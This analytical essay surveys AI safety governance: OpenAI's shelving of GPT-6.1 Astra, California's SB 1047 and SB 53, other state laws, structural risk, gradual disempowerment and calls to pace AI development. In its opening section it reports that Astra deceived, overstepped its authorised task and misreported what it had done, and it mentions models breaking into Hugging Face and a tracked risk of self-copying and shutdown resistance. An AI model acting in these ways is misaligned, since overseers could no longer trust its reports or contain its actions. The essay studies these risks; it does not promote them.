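A framework can influence what people do even if it guarantees nothing. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first Critical one OpenAI had given.

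OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It did not halt all development of Astra, and some training continued under the new rules while OpenAI was still putting them into practice. The company attributed the slowdown both to the threshold and to its models' recent break-in at Hugging Face.

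On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

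Both tests concern what the model tends to do rather than the most dangerous things it could do, and neither sets a threshold in deaths or dollars. A model could fail both by tidying up files that nobody asked it to touch and then denying it. OpenAI may still have been applying its framework, which calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with strong cyber abilities. In August it had also promised to require better evidence of alignment throughout training. Whichever rule it used, the company gave up a planned release of a model it had described as state of the art.

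That is the best evidence for the companies' side, and it shows that safety teams sometimes stop a product. It doesn't refute Coggins and colleagues, who asked what OpenAI must do rather than what it might choose to do. The public also learned of the decision from the *Wall Street Journal* before the company confirmed it.

### How companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked beyond the frameworks to how companies describe safety in public. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, all collected by July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and nine help or research pages.

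The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some people's power seem natural. Two of them developed a list of themes, tested it on samples from each company and revised it. One of them then coded the whole collection. The researchers looked at both what the companies discussed and how the companies presented themselves.

The companies accepted some responsibility themselves and assigned some to governments, researchers and users, whom they expected to report problems and not to trust the systems too much. They were much vaguer about accountability, by which De and colleagues mean the duty to explain and justify harm that has actually happened. The companies' documents rarely made clear who would face consequences. In the housing case, everyone would share responsibility for improving the model, but the four hundred families would still not know whom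 to ask for their money.

The companies claimed authority partly through expertise. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of advanced AI on society. This argument treats building the technology as a qualification for guarding against it. OpenAI also named the directors, generals and security officials who advised it, and Anthropic pointed to a trust that helps guide its leadership. Google thought self-regulation and co-regulation worked best in the vast majority of cases, but said that leaving decisions about the most transformative uses of AI to companies "would be undemocratic".

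The documents also described safety as work that never ends. Laboratory tests can't reveal every misuse, so the companies release a product gradually, learn from what happens and adjust. Gradual release is a sensible way to find some faults, but it makes the public part of the test. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The comparison doesn't entirely favor Anthropic, because a nuclear operator answers to an inspector who can shut the plant.

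The study can't show how common these themes are in everything the companies publish, because searching for "responsibility" and "accountability" favors pages about them, and Google's ranking helped choose the sample. De and colleagues also start from a broad idea of safety that includes inclusion and equitable access, so they were bound to find the companies' version narrow. Their evidence on regulation is more direct. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. But the companies wanted some rules, including public transparency about their risk policies, which is close to what the states later required.

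### From a vetoed bill to a law on transparency

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further. The legislature passed it in 2024. While the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Tech Policy Press pointed out that a model could be safe under SB 1047 but fail the standard in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination. The reverse was also possible. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed a different one, SB 53, a year later.

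| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Mass casualties" from weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a barely supervised model; also comparable grave harms | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident |
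| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | A safety protocol and a means of full shutdown; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A published framework and a report on the model |
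| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than a billion dollars in property losses, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

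A large developer has to publish how it assesses these risks and then follow what it has published. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers. These provisions partly answer the complaint that a framework is only a PDF file. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document California requires, and OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it goes beyond the law in places.

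New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would also have required an annual audit.

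### A billion dollars at once, or $1,200 a million times

Suppose a property company in California uses a frontier model as an agent. While running unsupervised, the model breaks into the company's bank and sends $1.01 billion to accounts from which nobody can recover it. The loss exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold and comes from a single incident, and an unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of covered conduct.

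The model could also cause a larger loss without attacking anyone, by misreading a clause in the leases. If it recommended keeping $1,200 too much of each departing tenant's deposit, and a clerk approved the payments, a million tenants would lose $1.2 billion in total, $190 million more than the bank lost.

The deposits fall outside the definition for two reasons. A long series of small losses is hard to describe as a single incident. Even if a court added the losses together, an honest misreading that a clerk approves does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control.

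Both the company frameworks and the state laws cover the theft. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish how it decides whether the model has abilities that could cause such a loss, and it must summarise its assessment at release. OpenAI would use its cyber evaluations and tiers for this. The developer would have 15 days to report the theft to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a developer covered by New York's law would have 72 hours to report it. In the case of the deposits, SB 53 doesn't require developers to test whether a model can read a lease or to report it when the model can't. The tenants could use consumer law or sue the property company, but few people hire a lawyer over $1,200.

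A third case is harder to classify. If the unsupervised agent stole $1,200 from each of a million tenants in one afternoon, the conduct would be on the list and the $1.2 billion total would be high enough, but lawyers could argue over whether the thefts were one incident or a million.

None of these losses would come near OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. "Hundreds of billions" must mean at least $200 billion, and the bank theft is about 0.5% of that. The company's legal document uses a lower figure of $1 billion, so OpenAI now works with two definitions of the worst kind of harm. Its summary of the legal threshold refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", but California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so a cyberattack on a chemical plant that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold.

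### Are the thresholds in the right place?

Thresholds keep the burden small. A start-up with ten employees doesn't need a department to write frameworks, and a state office with few experts can concentrate on a handful of companies. Special rules for catastrophes also make sense because ordinary law handles them worst. The tenants can at least in principle get their deposits back, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

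Thresholds are also easier to enforce, because the attorney general can check how much computation a company used, what it earned and whether it published the required documents. The number of casualties doesn't make enforcement easier, since nobody can measure before a release whether a model threatens 49 people or 51.

Catastrophe thresholds leave out diffuse harm. If the bank theft had a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss would be $10.1 million, less than a hundredth of the tenants' certain loss. Yet the law directs the developer's attention to the theft. Someone who thinks consumer protection works well can accept this, because another office is responsible for the deposits. It is harder to accept for harms that accumulate across society without anyone breaking a law, because no office is responsible for them.

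The tests have a similar bias, because OpenAI tracks only what it can measure. A danger may stay off the main list because nobody has built a good evaluation for it. In 2025 the company put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a lower category, for research, partly because it thought its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. Coggins and colleagues rightly object that a harm can be severe without being measurable, but a company could not use a threshold for something nobody can measure to decide when to stop.

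The other gap is that smaller developers are not covered. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed. It keeps the same limit of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's, and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. A firm that trained a model only on biology, using a hundredth of the computation in California's limit, could create a serious risk without having any duties under the law. However, SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers than SB 1047 would have, and a state department must review each year whether the definitions of who is covered need updating.

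### A safe model or a published procedure

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It treated safety as a property of the model, however difficult that was to prove. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a procedure, follow it and report safety incidents.

A company could set a very lenient threshold for biological weapons in its framework, run the tests it promised, publish the results and release a model that later helps someone poison a town's water. It might not have broken California's AI safety law, whereas a company that released a harmless model but forgot to publish a framework would have. If the first company advertised its compliance with the safety law, many customers would think the model was safe. The company could benefit from this equivocation without saying anything false.

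OpenAI has proposed a way to combine the two meanings. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case like those in the nuclear industry. Producing the document is still a procedure, but the document addresses whether the particular model is safe enough to keep training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

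Auditors in Illinois will face the same choice from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass the company with the lenient threshold. To find the fault, the auditor would have to judge whether the threshold itself was adequate.

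## Harm without a faulty system: structural risk, gradual disempowerment and resilience

Company frameworks, state laws and the European Code of Practice all focus on the dangers of particular models. Some researchers think AI could do great harm even if every model worked as intended and nobody misused one. If they are right, preventing that harm requires changing the incentives and institutions around AI, and AI safety needs historians and economists as well as engineers.

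### Adding structure to accident and misuse

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI's risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. The remedies then focus on that step too, such as making engineers more careful or punishing the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

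Their historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a series of mostly defensive decisions into a much larger war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody had misused them.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

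Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

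Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Replacing an engineer achieves little if anyone else in the job would have come under the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche. The same reasoning applies between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that America would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage. If each side suspects the other of adopting them, both may end up with weapons that neither wanted.

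Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose research by social scientists and historians, and norms and institutions that many companies or countries adopt together. These remedies imply that the situation rewards risk and that nobody can change it alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that collective action needs a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor them and credible punishment. But they point out that rival countries have managed it before, as with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

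Nearly every harm has some structural cause, so the limits of "structural risk" are hard to set. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* considers reserving the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but notes that the boundaries would be vague.

The term "structural" also affects who gets the blame. In a discussion of Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber's engineers chose to switch off the brake, and their managers helped to create the pressure. A structural account can explain what both groups did without excusing either, but a company's lawyers might use it to avoid blame.

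### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that many smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" risk, disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is the possibility of a sudden, enormous event, usually caused by a superintelligent machine.

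Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, and deepfakes have left people unsure what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, causing a blackout that a society in better condition might have survived. Instead, markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments facing their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

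Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. In her view, people who study surveillance or discrimination may also be studying existential risk, so separating AI ethics from AI safety leaves dangers that researchers in neither field are monitoring.

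One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned a regional crisis into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread quickly, but economies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario also includes many malicious actors, from criminals who take over household devices to laboratories that develop pathogens, so although it shows how harms might combine, it doesn't show how a catastrophe could happen without misuse.

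### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which humanity loses control of its future without any attacker, even though each AI system does what its owner asks. Companies, governments and individuals bring this about by adopting AI for ordinary reasons.

Kulveit and colleagues start by arguing that societies serve people because people influence them. People do this explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, cultures and states need human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit influence more important, and think people overlook it because it has never been absent.

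In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can afford it because an employer wants that person's work. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, wages will no longer be people's main source of income. A company that insists on close human supervision of AI may lose business to one that doesn't. People will also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, so employers will turn to AI sooner.

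Culture has depended on people to keep its ideas and customs alive, and those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea going without any human community to support it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes displayed in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could easily be led to display the same personality.

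States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. "Rentier states", which live off oil and similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live off taxes on AI companies to behave the same way. Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 euros of tax from its citizens, so that a general strike threatens most of its income. If AI companies later pay 90 of every 100 euros, a strike threatens at most 10, even though every citizen still has a vote. If the police were automated, the government would also no longer depend on officers who could refuse to break up the strike.

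Using one of these systems to fix another could create new problems. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would be fed but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If the state regulated culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read. If people took more direct control of the state, a distorted culture would have more influence over its decisions. Companies could also spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising for more of it, much as tobacco companies once influenced both laws and attitudes.

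In the milder outcome, people grow richer but their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening that of people through faster democratic processes and rules that keep laws understandable. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI would probably be temporary, because companies would have a reason to evade rules that reduce their profits, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They therefore also want basic research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping whole societies of people and machines responsive to human values. Their argument implies that institutions treat people well partly because they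 need them, and that this need may not last.

### Loyal assistants, votes and shares

A serious objection to the gradual disempowerment scenario is that, if everyone had a capable and loyal AI assistant, it could bargain, read legislation and organise the neighbours on its user's behalf. This would make Christiano's narrow kind of alignment much more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their remedies, but they don't think aligning individual systems is enough. A tenant's perfectly loyal assistant can still lose to the better one that a landlord can afford. An assistant may also rightly advise its user to delegate more work to AI because everyone else is doing so, but if everyone takes this advice, people as a whole lose influence.

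The assistant may also gain influence over its user. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines a system that can only talk. It gains power as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how soon that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but answers can do more harm as the user checks fewer of them. A tenant who checked every suggestion in January would have caught a wrong deadline for an appeal, but by December the same tenant might check one in fifty and could miss it.

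*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, warns against treating all deference as disempowerment, since following good advice can be sensible. It also suggests how individual habits could affect society. People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those who use AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

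Another objection is that people will keep formal power because they own the companies and elect the governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians might still pass laws while AI systems advised them, drafted the text and interpreted existing law. On ownership, they cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution despite its wealth.

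The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. The aristocrats lost power to other people, not to machines. Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while the state still needs its citizens may last after that need ends, which is a reason to strengthen those institutions early.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but it sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. By this test, votes and property rights matter even when people rarely use them well. For example, a parliament that has let AI write its laws for ten years can still resume writing them itself if someone there still knows how.

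*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that knowledge could disappear. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI, so institutions cut it. Officials then lose practice and eventually can't challenge the systems they have delegated to. Each step is plausible but not inevitable. To keep its clerks in practice, a housing office could make them decide one application in ten without AI.

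*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to an assumption made by both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues that AI will keep improving without interruption while society weakens. A society in that much trouble might struggle to keep building better AI. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes crashes and trade blocs, than against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario allows the economy to grow quickly throughout.

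Attention to gradual disempowerment has grown faster than the evidence for it. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper in 2025. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the idea to a general audience. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, helped fund the study of advice. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), even research on military AI alone still needs a clear, formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Without one, people might not notice they were losing control until they had already given up their authority.

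### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also look for safety outside the model. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously without escaping human control. They expect AI's economic effects to come slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and comply with regulations before a new ability makes much difference.

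They argue that whether a task is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main defences should therefore be "downstream", where someone would try to do the damage. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudsters whether or not they use AI. In the housing office, requiring a clerk's approval before any letter can close a file would protect the four hundred families even if the model remained easy to manipulate.

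Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It includes protecting the free press, building expertise in government, reporting incidents and helping defenders to use AI. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses measures such as licences and export controls to limit who can obtain powerful models. They think nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. They concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent machine harder to control.

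Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about harms that don't require a faulty system, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the press. They say their emphasis resembles Kasirzadeh's, but that her account still relies on attackers, whereas theirs is about "the current path of capitalism". They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a different lesson from self-driving cars. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise, another aggressive company, lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader. They think safety helped to cause commercial success, because regulators punish careless companies and bad publicity hurts them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of Uber can also be right, since Uber was under pressure before the crash and was punished afterwards.

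Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is a harder case for them. People can trace a crash to a car, but they still argue over what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on voters, journalists and regulators to adapt, and expect human control to remain central to how organisations use AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that those people will lose the leverage that makes institutions respond to them. If AI weakens the institutions that provide resilience, that resilience looks much less secure.

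### The argument after a year of rapid progress

Many readers misunderstood the word "normal". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they should have made it clearer that resilience also applies to diffuse risks. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, predicted that the phrase "normal technology" would catch on and that people would misinterpret it. The reviewer also noted that the original essay gives no reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) treated "normal" as a rhetorical move that educators should resist.

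The journalist Thompson (May 2026) took up the same question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was affecting the economy slowly, since unemployment was below 5% and even some occupations that seemed vulnerable were growing. But he thought that if AI systems had dangerous abilities that surprised even their developers, this could justify "extraordinary" regulation.

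Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens someone other than the culprit or bypasses normal lawmaking. They conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption doesn't protect against them. They argued instead that defenders gain at least as much from the technology. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that people can't match, and these tools became standard for defence even though anyone could download them.

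The following month, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, a measure that seems extraordinary by all three criteria. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained that such measures are attractive because a president acting alone can restrict a company, while resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to work together for years.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could have gradual effects and still be a break from earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing down would hurt defenders most if the technology is abnormal. People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology can therefore support the same policies.

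By November 2026, sceptics had a great deal of AI progress to explain. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalled that skilled forecasters had once given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved in July of that year. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams sympathises with sceptics such as Narayanan, but thinks their best arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will change the world. Those arguments offer some reassurance to people who fear a sudden takeover, but less to those who fear gradual disempowerment, which could happen without rapid change.

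Progress in mathematics doesn't refute the framework of Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish what AI can do from what society does with it. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself by building its own successors. In September, he wrote that people would keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and that this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. Fully autonomous self-improvement could remove the bottleneck, so Narayanan, a leading opponent of restricting models, considers it a better target for regulation than computing power or levels of harm.

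### What researchers would study

| Account | What goes wrong | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Competition pushes capable, well-meaning people into taking risks | History and social science; design of international institutions |
| Kasirzadeh | Lesser harms combine until society can't absorb a shock | Simulations of connected systems; early warnings across sectors |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Measures of human influence; AI delegates; alignment of whole societies |
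| Narayanan and Kapoor | People use AI for their own ends faster than institutions adapt | How attackers really use AI; downstream defences; incident reporting |

Testing a model before release would help with only a small part of this work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that people would have to manage much of the risk of gradual disempowerment downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of those measures without expecting an existential catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute already has a societal resilience team that tracks overreliance on AI.

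Measuring how much influence people have is harder than measuring what a model can do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Such figures can mislead. If a housing clerk approves 997 of a model's 1,000 recommendations, the clerk may be approving them without checking, or the recommendations may be good. The office could find out by secretly adding 20 bad ones. A clerk who rejects 18 of them still has real influence over the decisions, while one who rejects only two has very little.

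### When "unsafe" means "undesirable"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one". For example, keeping an emergency brake switched on may require a law, and passing one takes politics. But that doesn't make every political question about AI a safety question.

If AI safety means getting good outcomes from AI, the field includes taxes on AI companies' profits, the future of work and whether people should fall in love with chatbots. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's harm-based definition is narrower because it treats questions about power and legitimacy separately, but gradual disempowerment is mainly about power.

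Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both AI models and societies, to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, "individually or collectively". They say they aren't judging whether these systems are just. An engineer can compare a model's behaviour with its instructions, but a society has none, and its members want different things. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to cut the rent fund and 40% want to double it. Someone who calls the cut "misaligned" might mean that officials ignored the residents, or only that the majority was wrong.

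The word "unsafe" can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the residents vote, after a proper debate, to let an AI system award all the grants, and an opponent calls this unsafe. The opponent may mean that the city could never take the job back, because the clerks will have left and nobody will understand the records. Researchers can investigate that claim. But the opponent may instead believe that people ought to make such decisions, which is a respectable political view. Calling that view a safety concern makes it sound like a technical finding. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments lose legitimacy when they restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

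One way to keep the meanings apart is to follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* in reserving "unsafe" for losses of influence that people could not realistically reverse. A choice that the residents could later reverse would then not count as unsafe, even if it was unwise. The definition would still be political, because somebody has to judge whose influence matters. The paper also rates human influence from 0 to 1, but a single score does not show how influence is distributed. If landlords scored 0.9 and an equal number of tenants scored 0.1, the city would average 0.5, the same as a city where everyone scored 0.5.

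## The pace of development as the problem

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that competition can push careful people into risks that none of them would choose alone. In 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies began describing their own situation in much the same way, and some asked governments to slow the whole industry down.

Slowing everyone down makes sense if models are improving too fast for something else, such as safety research or lawmaking, to keep up. It also implies that competition sets the speed, since a company that could stop by itself without falling behind wouldn't need a law. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". He distinguishes it from progress in making models safe and skill at measuring risk, where most AI safety research has gone.

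### Earlier calls to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. The companies did not pause. In October 2025, the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people endorsed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

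*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign the 2023 letter, and that none had signed the 2025 statement by October of that year. Yet the leaders of all the major companies signed another statement in 2023, which warned of extinction but proposed no restrictions.

### A request for brakes

A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives, chief scientists and ordinary employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that nobody had the technical or governance tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international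 effort to develop those tools.

In their open letter, frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They want to prepare for a slowdown because, according to Notebookcheck, the companies think they may be close to automating AI research. After that, the pace of research would no longer depend on how fast people can work.

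Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where all would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. On this account, urging a company to be responsible achieves little, and someone has to change the rules for all of them. Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness helped people who disagree about when to slow development agree that they want a way to slow it.

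"Pacing" has since acquired several meanings. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, they gave governments no part in enforcing those limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means". A senator who hears that the whole industry supports pacing could easily mistake this for support for a particular bill.

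### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI development is speeding up comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

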